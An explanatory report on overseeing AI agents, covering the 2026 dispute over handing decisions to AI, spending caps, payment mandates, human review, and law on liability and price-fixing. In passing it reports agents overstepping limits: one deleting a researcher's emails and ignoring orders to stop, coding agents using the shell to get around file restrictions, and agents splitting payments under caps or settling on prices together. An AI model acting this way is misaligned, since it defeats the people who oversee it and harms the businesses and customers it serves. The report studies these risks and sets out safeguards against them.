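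Agents could check one another too, but models tend to make similar mistakes. Human officials also live under the laws they administer, as do their families, and they can refuse orders or leak documents. Kulveit and colleagues think that states serve people's needs in large part because people staff them. If they are right, the long record of controlling bureaucracies is little guide to controlling agents. If elections, courts and rival departments were the main reason instead, people could keep using them to control agents. It is hard to tell from history which explanation is right, because every bureaucracy so far has had people in it.

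### The 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

In late 2026 people at the leading AI companies argued publicly over whether humanity should hand decisions to AI at all. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had spoken at Harvard in October about a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take increasing control of companies and governments, and had urged his audience to reject it. He said that people in the industry expect this because they find it inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) is a version of the lecture, published as his own opinion rather than OpenAI's.

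*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes the same resignation. An unnamed employee of a large AI company told Teslo that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other once superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrived. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks, and one conversation cannot show how common the view is.

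In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited people familiar with internal discussions. The reasoning resembles the case for self-driving cars: if AI is demonstrably better at preventing deaths, insisting on human control may be irrational or even wrong.

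Mills also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic told Axios that Amodei has often argued publicly for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

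Two rivals had taken the opposite position without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month.

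Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Amodei too called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". He distinguished this from letting AI complete a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, and his view of that was mixed. He accepted that AI might need limits when it builds its successors, and that some uses might have to slow down or stop so that people could adjust to job losses.

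*Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) also quotes him accusing rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its report.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Most of them fit his distinction, since a medical or driving decision can count as a task. The distinction is harder to reconcile with a passage in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. That comes close to governing, though he presented it as one possibility and said the distribution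 could derive from human values.

Commentators disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds it consistent with Amodei's public statements over the years. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and cites more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. All the executives involved sell products that automate work, and they have commercial reasons to sound reassuring amid a public backlash against AI.

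Gradual disempowerment doesn't require anyone to favour it. Amodei, Altman and Wang all say they oppose handing society to AI, but *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Wang co-wrote in 2025, predicts that AI will replace human managers "not because anyone consciously aims to surrender authority" but because companies that refuse will lose money.

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task may also be hard to maintain. Suppose a city council lets agents draft the budget, assess welfare claims and plan police patrols. Each is a task, and the councillors still vote. But after ten years they may have no staff who could write a different budget, so rejecting the agents' draft would leave the city without one. Mowshowitz argues that no AI company has a workable plan for avoiding a handover once superintelligence exists. Apart from not building superintelligence, every alternative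 he knows of is at least as bad as a handover.

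## Limiting what an agent can spend, sign and change

A company that has come to depend too heavily on its purchasing agent to switch it off can still limit what the agent can do. These limits work best when they are enforced outside the model. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. If the agent had not had permission to delete email, it could not have removed anything, even if it ignored her instructions.

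The furniture maker's agent is about to pay a supplier $1,900 for 1,000 hinges. Someone may have stolen the agent's login, the supplier's bank details may be false, the company may already have plenty of hinges, or this may be the tenth such payment today. Each of the usual safeguards deals with only some of these problems.

### A separate identity and few permissions

If an AI agent signs in with the password of a company's human buyer, its payments are recorded as the buyer's, and nobody can tell afterwards which of them made a payment. The company also can't block the agent's access without blocking the buyer's. Giving the agent its own login and cryptographic key solves both problems and makes it harder for an outsider to impersonate the agent, but it doesn't stop the agent itself from ordering goods the company doesn't need.

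Card networks are building identity checks of this kind. Companies that connect shopping agents to Visa's system must register, so that Visa can check an agent's digital signature before releasing payment details. Visa also launched the Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help shops tell verified agents from malicious bots.

The next safeguard is to give the agent only the permissions its job requires, which security engineers call least privilege. The purchasing agent needs to read stock levels, draft orders and pay listed suppliers, but not to add suppliers, edit their bank details or raise its own spending limit. If a fraudster emails "new bank details" for the hinge supplier, the agent may believe the message but can't change the details on file. These restrictions don't stop it from ordering too many hinges from a listed supplier.

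Permissions are also hard to enforce when one tool can do many things, as when the coding agents used the shell to get around file restrictions. Yan built a program that reads the descriptions of an agent's tools and sorts them into categories such as spending and deleting, so that one rule can cover a whole category. In a simulation where the user had banned a category, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category. Referring unclear cases to the user reduced the misses to 11%, but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. Yan does not consider the program reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

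### Many payments just under the cap

Suppose the furniture maker caps each payment at $2,000. The $1,900 payment still passes, and so does the next one, because the cap doesn't limit the total. The table shows how much an agent could commit to without anyone's approval as the limits get stricter.

| Limits in force | What the agent can still do | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 per payment | Make ten payments of $1,900 every working day for a month (21 days) | $399,000 |
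| The same, plus a hinge budget of $10,000 a month | Sign five three-year supply contracts at $1,900 a month each | $342,000 over three years |
| The same, plus a limit of $20,000 a month on new commitments, counting each contract's full value | Place orders within the $10,000 budget, but sign none of those contracts | $10,000 a month |

The first total is almost everything the furniture maker could raise in cash and loans. A monthly budget prevents that but would still allow the contracts, because their first month costs only $9,500. The third limit would block even one of them, because each is worth $68,400 over its full term. Smaller commitments can still add up to $120,000 over a year, so someone has to check the totals from time to time.

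An agent can make many small payments without malicious intent. If larger payments have to wait for the buyer's approval and the agent's goal is to keep the shelves full, splitting one $19,000 order into ten is faster.

Separation of duties can prevent some losses that spending caps allow. For example, the agent orders hinges, a warehouse worker confirms the delivery, and ordinary payment software releases the money only if the order, delivery note and invoice match. The company then doesn't pay for hinges that never arrive, but it still pays for hinges it didn't need, because all three documents match. Replacing the warehouse worker with a second agent would save money, but the two agents might make the same mistake.

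### How a mandate proves consent

A shop that receives an order from an agent has no obvious way to know whether a person wanted the purchase. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to address this problem and has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that creates open standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two signed records, called mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the Payment Mandate covers how it may pay.

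If the user is present, the agent fills a basket and the shop signs it. The user then sees the basket on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary software rather than a language model, and confirms the purchase, for example with a fingerprint. This creates both signed mandates. The shop checks the first against the basket, and the payment companies check the second. Both contain a hash, a short code that is calculated from the basket and changes if anyone alters it, so a thief can't use the approval for one basket to pay for another.

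A user who won't be present for a purchase signs "open" mandates in advance, which set limits instead of listing a finished basket. In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the user gives an agent one hour to buy limited-edition gold sneakers from a named shop for up to $200. The agent finds them for $199 and signs the final mandates with its own key. The shop and the payment companies then check the purchase against the user's limits.

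The protocol's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains hidden instructions. They treat every agent as a potential attacker and require ordinary code, not a language model, to do the checking. They accept that a hijacked agent may still choose a bad product, and rely on the limits to contain the loss.

For the furniture maker, a mandate might allow orders of up to 1,000 hinges from three named suppliers. It would prove that the $1,900 payment was within limits that somebody at the company had signed, but not that this person had read the limits carefully or that $1.90 per hinge was a good price. The designers have so far defined limits on such things as shops, items, amounts and dates, but not on the length of a contract. Companies can add new types of limit.

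How well the checks work also depends on who carries them out. AP2 has five roles, including the agent, the shop and the source of the card details, and allows one company to fill all of them. A company that did so would be checking its own work. The checks would still catch an agent's mistakes, but they would offer less protection against a company that gains from every sale.

The card networks have related schemes. Mastercard has worked with Google on Verifiable Intent, a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised, and planned to build it into its own service for agents. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 defines how users delegate authority and how companies communicate it, while Verifiable Intent provides proof that others can check independently. Visa issues a card token specific to each agent, which is used in place of the card number. The user authenticates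 a purchase instruction with a passkey, a login credential stored on their own device.

Visa (2026) announced in July that agents were completing real purchases at independent shops in Europe, within limits set by cardholders. This shows the technology works outside a test shop. A scheme's success also depends on how often agents buy the wrong thing within those limits, and on who wins the disputes that follow.

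### What banks can see

The bank that issued the card has to decide whether to release the money, often knowing less than the shop. It can tell that the card is valid but not necessarily whether the agent should be making this purchase. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of someone who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. Five purchases of $70 would exceed that limit, although each would look fine on its own.

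AP2 has two kinds of spending limit. An "amount range" applies to each payment and can be checked without knowing what the agent has already spent. A "budget" applies to the total, so somebody has to keep a running count of the agent's spending. AP2 also forbids an agent's software from using one permission for several overlapping purchases. Payment companies may reject such purchases but don't have to, so the protection depends partly on code written by the agent's own supplier.

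EMVCo, which writes technical standards for card payments, has proposed a shared record of these permissions, called "Intent Services". Banks, shops and other authorised companies could check whether a permission is still active before a payment, and use the record in any later dispute. The draft came out on 1 September 2026, and PYMNTS notes that no company has to adopt it. Later work may add a way to notify the bank that an AI system made the purchase.

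Under AP2, any company involved in a payment may challenge it through existing checks such as 3-D Secure, which can ask the customer to confirm in a banking app. Banks can therefore already require a person to approve an unusual payment. If a bank did this for every purchase, agents couldn't buy things while their owners were asleep, and customers would soon tap "confirm" out of habit.

These limits don't help if the agent logs in to online banking with the customer's own password. The agent can then do anything the customer can, including transfer money to new accounts. A bank can try to block automated logins, but an agent working in the customer's own browser may be hard to distinguish from the customer. Offering agents a narrow and visible way to pay is probably a more lasting solution, provided customers find it easier than sharing a password.

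### Delays, logs and revocation

Suppose the furniture maker holds every payment to a new supplier for one working day. If a software fault produces ten payments of $1,900, the buyer can cancel all $19,000 the next morning, before any money leaves. The delay helps only if someone checks the held payments. The company may also lose early-payment discounts, and the delay would not work for some of the purchases AP2 was designed for, such as buying concert tickets as soon as they become available.

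For actions that people can reverse, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. This takes less effort than an approval prompt, but if the user is distracted, the action goes ahead, whereas an unanswered prompt would stop it. Signing a contract or paying a new supplier should therefore still require the user's explicit approval.

A log can reveal what a check on single payments missed, such as ten payments to one supplier in a day, though it prevents nothing by itself. In AP2, the shop and the payment processor return signed receipts, which together with the mandates show what the user approved and what each company saw. For privacy, the shop receives the purchase details and the payment companies receive the payment details, so someone has to combine the two to see the whole transaction. AP2 doesn't specify how long companies must keep these records or how anyone would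 retrieve them in a dispute.

The last safeguard is revocation, or withdrawing a permission, which affects only future payments and contracts. An expiry date ends a permission without anyone having to remember to revoke it, and AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish its task. If the furniture maker's higher Christmas spending limit expired on 31 December, nobody would have to lower it in January. AP2 also recommends that the shopping agent give users a way to manage active long-lasting permissions.

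Revocation is harder when the agent has passed its authority on. Cancelling the agent's permission should also cancel its sub-agents' permissions, but this works only if the system has recorded who delegated what to whom. Delegation can also multiply a spending limit. If an agent gives each of five sub-agents a copy of its $10,000 budget, they can spend $50,000 between them, rather than the $10,000 they could spend if they had to share the original. The current version of AP2 does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another.

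### When users write the rules

Caps and mandates protect people only if somebody sets firm limits, and Yan's August 2026 experiment suggests that many people would rather not set them. Participants who wrote "allow", "ask" or "never" rules in advance blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who reviewed every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They let through about 1.4 more unwanted actions per person, out of seven.

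This main result covers all 113 participants. The initial 94 were randomly assigned to groups, and the gap among them was 25.0 points, but only 16 of them wrote rules. Yan then recruited more people for the rule-writing group alone, bringing it to 35. The larger sample gives a more precise estimate, but not everyone in it was randomly assigned. The two results are compatible, since the interval for the smaller sample runs from 9.8 to 40.2 points.

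The rules themselves let little of the overreach through. The 35 rule writers faced 245 overreaching actions. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 through. Their "ask" rules sent the other 199 back to the rule writers, who approved 133 (67%). People without rules approved the same kinds of action only 40% of the time. If the rule writers had been as strict when asked, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, roughly the same as the group without rules.

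Part of the difference could arise because people who had chosen "never" for private data did not see those requests. But this can't explain most of it. Even if people without rules had refused all 46 of the actions that the rules settled, their approval rate for the rest would have been only about 50%. Participants may have felt that writing a rule had already dealt with the risk, or they may have trusted an assistant that appeared to respect their rules. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

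Of the 70 attempts to read private data, 36 succeeded. If every rule writer had chosen "never" for that category, the group would have blocked 54% of all overreach instead of 40%, without hindering the task.

But the participants could not know this in advance, and "never" would have been a bad choice for spending because the user wanted the assistant to book a ride to the airport. The four categories may have been too broad. A person who hesitates to allow or forbid all spending might readily allow up to $50 with one taxi company.

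Yan suggests that software could detect repeated approvals and offer to turn them into a narrower rule of this kind. That would mean fewer requests, but if the user had been approving them without reading, the rule would give standing permission for actions the user had never checked. It would be safer to base such suggestions on requests that the user had evidently examined before approving.

The rules also saved little time, although they cut the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9. Including the time spent writing the rules, participants took 129 seconds instead of 142, a difference that could be chance. The saving would probably grow over weeks of use, since people write the rules only once.

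The furniture maker has the same choice. If it tells the agent to ask about long contracts, the decision falls to a buyer who may be too busy to consider it carefully. A rule against signing for more than a year settles the matter in advance, though the company will occasionally miss a good three-year deal.

### Making human attention count

Some decisions will still reach a person. Mitchell and colleagues list ways to help that person decide well, drawing mostly on research into other kinds of automation and AI advice. Researchers have tested few of these methods on agents.

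One safeguard is to review related actions together. A buyer who sees ten hinge payments one at a time may approve them all, but a daily list grouped by supplier would make them stand out. With a one-day hold on payments, the buyer could catch the pattern before any money left. Reviewing an agent's plan has a similar advantage because it shows the whole job at once. The high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code is encouraging, but it comes from normal use and doesn't show whether plan review reduces harm.

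Companies can also save people's attention for doubtful or irreversible actions. Yan's experiment tested part of this idea, because the group with an automated reviewer had to decide on only 10 of the 18 actions. These people were no stricter than those who saw every action, but the sessions involved only about two minutes of decisions, which was too short to show much fatigue. In Turan's simulation, sending only the riskiest actions to a reviewer had a clear benefit, but the reviewer was a formula. An experiment that sorted actions by whether anyone could undo them, and followed human reviewers over a full working week, would be more informative than either study.

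Deliberate friction makes people think before they approve. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's, or answer a question such as "What evidence would change your mind?" The furniture maker's buyer might have to name a preferred supplier before seeing the agent's choice. This should reduce anchoring. But an extra minute on each of 300 daily orders would take five hours, so it makes sense only for a few large orders. Most of the evidence for friction comes from studies of AI advice, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI.

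A company can measure its reviewers' attention to an agent's requests by planting errors, as Anthropic did when it showed professional testers a dangerous command. The furniture maker could add two bad orders a day to the queue and have software withdraw them before payment. After ten days, a buyer who catches half of all bad orders would almost certainly catch at least five of the twenty, while one who catches 14% would typically catch two or three. If one real order in a thousand is harmful, the planted orders would also make the buyer see bad orders nearly eight times as often. That might help the buyer stay alert, although Anthropic's experiment does not show that planted errors improve attention.

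The company could instead record how quickly people approve requests. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that a measure can stop working once it becomes a target. A buyer who knows the software times each review can leave an order open without reading it. Planted errors are harder to cheat, though they could become just as unpopular if managers used the results to set pay.

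Rotation, breaks and shared shifts deal with fatigue more directly. The buyer might review orders for an hour, then spend an hour visiting suppliers or negotiating by hand. Regular practice without AI also preserves the knowledge a reviewer needs to recognise a bad order, and makes it easier for the company to take purchasing back. The case for both rotation and practice is strong in aviation and industrial control, but how much practice someone needs to stay competent at overseeing agents is still a guess, and probably depends on how quickly the work changes.

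These remedies all take working time, and their benefits are hard to see. A company that rewards its buyer for the number of orders processed will undo most of the remedies. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend rewarding careful review and keeping the approver's job separate from that of anyone who gains when the agent's work goes through. At the furniture maker, the production manager who is waiting for the hinges should not approve the payment.

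## Law on oversight, liability and the legal status of agents

A small furniture maker in the EU, Singapore or the United States can generally let an agent buy hinges without human supervision. Some official rules on human oversight are voluntary, and the binding ones mostly cover other uses of AI or don't apply yet. For purchasing, the law matters mainly because it determines who pays when the agent causes a loss.

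### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider, usually the developer, to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

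According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the company that uses the system, called the deployer, also has duties. It must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell workers before using the system in their workplace. It must suspend use of the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

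These duties require much more than having a person present. Effective oversight needs information, time, competence, authority and the ability to reverse decisions, and the two articles cover all of these except time. A company could give a trained reviewer 300 decisions a day and argue that it had complied, although a regulator might answer that this reviewer lacks the "necessary support". Neither article specifies what share of errors overseers must catch.

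Overseers may also get the hardest cases. Article 14 is partly meant for risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity among those requirements. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, people seldom caught those an automated check had missed.

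Reviewers can also be aware of automation bias without resisting it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier describe how responsibility for the problem is divided unevenly between providers and deployers. Article 14 places the duty on the provider, who designs the interface, but the deployer decides how many requests each reviewer gets and whether reviewers earn bonuses for speed.

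Technical standards could define "effectively" in terms an inspector can test. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports one published standard, on quality management. In the meantime, companies can consult national guidance such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

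### Which agents the duties cover, and when

The Act has no separate category for agents, but its existing definitions cover them, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*. The Commission calls its views on agents preliminary. Article 14 applies to an agent only if it is high-risk. An agent can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, or because its purpose is on a list of uses in eight areas, such as employment, essential services and law enforcement.

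The EU's list of high-risk AI uses includes recruiting people, according to the European Commission's *Employment* page, but not purchasing goods such as hinges. An agent like Mona, which hired the staff of the Stockholm café, could therefore well be high-risk. The list also covers agents that judge a person's creditworthiness, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude those that assess only companies, even if the owner personally guarantees the loan. The list protects people from decisions about them but does little to protect a company from its own agent.

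The draft would close some loopholes. A provider can't avoid high-risk status just by adding a human approver. Linked agents that together serve a listed purpose count as one system, so splitting a hiring decision among five agents wouldn't avoid that status either. The European Commission also proposes to treat a product as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule out the listed uses. A line in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising showed the agent hiring people. A company that turns a general office agent into a recruitment tool may also take on the provider's duties in addition to its own. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

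None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Legislators blamed late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Systems on the market by those dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly, though providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Since developers often replace the model inside an agent, an agent's exemption may depend on whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

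The same amendment weakened an existing duty. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. They now have to take measures to support this understanding, without having to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. This may spare small firms some pointless training courses, but it also removes one legal reason to keep reviewers competent.

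The EU's data protection law partly fills the gap for decisions about people. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, generally gives individuals the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. In their guidance on that right, European regulators reject token human involvement and require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. The right protects individuals, such as job applicants, but not companies.

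### Singapore and the United States

Singapore's framework for agents deals with oversight more directly but is not binding. The government launched it in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and SingaporeLegalAdvice's *What is the New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI?* describes it as a set of guidelines. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that an update on 20 May added case studies and advice on multi-agent systems, agents from outside suppliers and automation bias. The framework is therefore meant to make oversight effective, and unlike the AI Act it covers a purchasing agent. A company that ignores it faces no penalty for that alone, though a court might use it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

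In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. It asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on agents' identity and authorisation by 2 April, according to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). Pillsbury's *NIST AI Agent Standards* adds that officials planned listening sessions with people from finance, health care and education. In February, NIST was "interested in launching a project" to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents, according to Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity, authorization standards*.

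NIST's standards are normally voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. An identity standard would help a company trace a payment after a loss, but it wouldn't require a person to look at or understand the invoice.

### Why an AI agent is not an agent in law

A human buyer who works for the furniture maker is its agent in the legal sense. The buyer has agreed to act for the company and under its control, owes it loyalty, and can bind it to contracts. An AI agent can bind the company too, but for a different reason. Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, quotes the Duke law professor Deborah DeMott, who explains that an AI system "lacks capacity" to be an agent under the common law. It can't consent to the relationship or owe duties. The law treats it as a tool, and Better Markets argues that a company is responsible for the tools it uses.

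Courts have so far mostly agreed. After Air Canada's chatbot described a refund policy that didn't exist, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about C$800. Families are also suing the insurer UnitedHealth over an AI model that they say wrongly denied care to elderly patients. They allege that the company knew the model had a 90% error rate. A court let the case go ahead and ordered the insurer to disclose information about the algorithm.

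Better Markets expects courts to eventually apply something close to strict liability, where a company pays for harm its agents cause even if it took reasonable care. These cases don't establish that standard. The Canadian tribunal found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care over its chatbot's accuracy, which is ordinary negligence, and the UnitedHealth ruling only allowed the claims to proceed.

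The rule is clearer for contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, two parties' software can form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed the terms. The furniture maker therefore can't escape a deal merely by showing that nobody at the company read it.

A company might escape a deal its agent made by showing that the supplier knew the deal was a mistake. A Singapore case shows how difficult this can be when software makes the deal. In 2017 a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine let a customer's program sell at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine reversed the trades. Singapore's highest court ruled in 2020 that Quoine had no right to do so. The court asked what the customer's programmer had known or believed, because the program only carried out its instructions. A language-model agent writes its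 own messages as it goes and may make a deal that nobody foresaw, so it is less clear whose knowledge a court should examine.

A 2024 model law from the UN's trade law commission includes an optional rule on unexpected actions by software. One party could not rely on an action by the other party's software if the software's user could not reasonably have expected it and the first party knew or should have known this. The rule would help a company whose software agreed to an absurd price, but it applies only in countries that have enacted it, and it would rarely let a company out of a deal that is merely bad.

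### Who pays for an unwanted contract

Suppose the furniture maker has told its agent never to sign a contract longer than a year. The agent still agrees to buy 1,000 hinges a month for three years at $1.90 each, a commitment of $68,400. The company finds out the next day and wants to cancel.

A limit on an agent's authority gives the company more legal protection if the other side can see it. If the agent exceeds a limit that the supplier had no reason to suspect, the company is probably bound. A secret instruction to a human buyer wouldn't normally protect the company either, if the buyer appeared to have the authority to sign. The company would have a much better case if the agent had shown the supplier a signed mandate with a one-year limit.

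Cancelling usually costs less than the full $68,400, because the supplier can claim only what it has lost. If each hinge costs $1.30 to make and the supplier has spare capacity, it loses 60 cents of profit on each of the 36,000 hinges, or $21,600. If it has no spare capacity and can sell the same hinges to someone else for $1.80, it loses 10 cents on each, or $3,600.

The furniture maker may then try to recover the money from the agent's developer. It would have to show that the developer broke a promise or was careless, and the developer would reply that the furniture maker gave the agent the power to sign. Software contracts commonly limit damages to the fees the customer has paid over some period. If the fee is $20,000 a year and the cap is one year's fees, the furniture maker could recover at most $20,000, and quite possibly nothing. It can't recover anything from the agent, which has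 no money of its own.

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This applies to both the developer and the furniture maker. But the law creates no new liability, and defendants can still argue that something else caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that other people share the blame. In practice, many defendants who would have blamed the AI's autonomy may now argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

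The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it makes manufacturers pay for harm from a defect even if they were careful. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026, to products that reach the market after that date. A court can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. These presumptions should matter a great deal with AI, because an injured person can rarely explain what went wrong inside a model.

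However, only individuals can claim, and only for certain harms, mainly injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. The furniture maker can't claim its $21,600, because it is a company and its loss is purely financial. If the agent had bought weak hinges and a cabinet door had fallen on a customer, the customer could have claimed from the furniture maker without proving carelessness. The company could then have sought the money from the hinge supplier. This liability gives the company a reason to check which suppliers its agent chooses, but not how long the agent's contracts last.

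When several companies' systems contribute to one loss, the law can make each company liable for the full amount and leave them to divide the cost among themselves. Better Markets argues that this gives the developer, the data supplier and the user each a reason to monitor their own risks. Shared liability works best when at least one of them did something wrong. In the invented hinge shortage, nineteen workshops' agents ordered extra stock in response to a higher price, and a court might well find that none of the workshops had been careless.

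### Could software run a company?

Some of these problems might seem easier if the agent itself were a legal person, able to own money and be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the Commission never proposed one. If agents were legal persons, a company could give a risky agent very little money, and victims would have nobody to sue who could compensate them.

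The US states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have laws that deny legal personhood to AI. Ohio legislators introduced a bill in 2025 that would do the same and also bar AI systems from serving as company directors or officers.

Company law often has the same effect for directors. In Delaware, where many large US companies register, every director of a corporation must be a natural person, meaning a human. Britain requires each company to have at least one human director. The vending-machine agent that created a board of directors and made a customer chairman had therefore not created a legal board, and it couldn't have sat on a real one. For the same reason, Luna could choose the shop's workers, but Andon Labs had to be their employer.

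These rules guarantee that a person is legally responsible, but that person can still leave the decisions to an agent. Directors must stay reasonably informed, yet a board can accept an agent's recommendation at every meeting. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from staff or outside experts. It is unsettled how far that protection would extend to directors who relied on an agent's report they couldn't assess.

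The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that US law already allows a program to control a company with no people in it. A person sets up a limited liability company (LLC), a type of business whose owners are called members and which needs no board. The person writes an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a particular program decides, then leaves, so the company has no members. The LLC is still a legal person that can own property and sign contracts.

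The last step is the weak point, because many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override this in some states, or that two such companies could own each other. Critics reply that a court would be unlikely to accept an arrangement that legislators never intended. The state laws against AI personhood may not settle the dispute, since the legal person in Bayern's scheme is the company, not the AI.

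There are practical obstacles too. US banks generally have to identify a person who controls a company before opening its first account, and someone has to handle its taxes. A company whose human owners never read anything seems a much more likely route to the same result, and it is legal.

### Price-fixing without human intent

If the owners of two hinge suppliers agree to charge $1.90, they commit a crime in the United States and can go to prison for up to ten years. The law is much less clear if their AI agents settle on that price without any person intending it.

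The main US antitrust law, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Two companies that only watch and match each other's prices don't break it, even if customers pay as much as they would under a cartel. Calvano's pricing programs kept prices high without exchanging messages, so they would probably be legal. EU law makes a similar distinction between coordinating with rivals and adapting independently to what they do.

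An exchange of emails such as "Let's both stay above $1.90" looks far more like an agreement. But a crime under the Sherman Act also requires intent. In 2015 US prosecutors obtained their first guilty plea in a case about online pricing software. The defendant, a poster seller named David Topkins, had personally agreed on prices with rivals and used the software to carry out the plan. A prosecutor would struggle to prove intent if an owner had only told an agent to maximise profit. A customer suing for damages wouldn't need to prove criminal intent, but would need to persuade a court that the agents' messages count as an agreement between the companies.

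Authorities in the EU may find this easier, because companies there are responsible for price agreements that their employees make, even if managers knew nothing, and authorities can fine a company for negligence as well as intent. A court might treat a company's own software like an employee. In *Eturas*, a 2016 case about a Lithuanian travel booking system, the system's operator had sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. The Court of Justice held that courts may presume that agencies which knew of the message colluded, unless they distanced themselves from it, but that sending the message didn't prove that an agency had read it.

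Proof of knowledge matters in both systems, which could discourage oversight. A supplier that finds a price agreement in its agent's emails has to stop it or risk liability, while a supplier that never reads them may claim ignorance. US courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but usually only with proof that somebody suspected the truth and avoided confirming it. A duty to search agents' messages for price agreements would remove the advantage of not looking.

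Legislators have concentrated instead on competitors that all use the same pricing program. A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits using such a program as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and prohibits coercing others to adopt its recommended prices. The law would help if the hinge suppliers bought a common pricing service, but it is less suited to two separate agents that found the same price on their own.

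### Circuit breakers and trading controls

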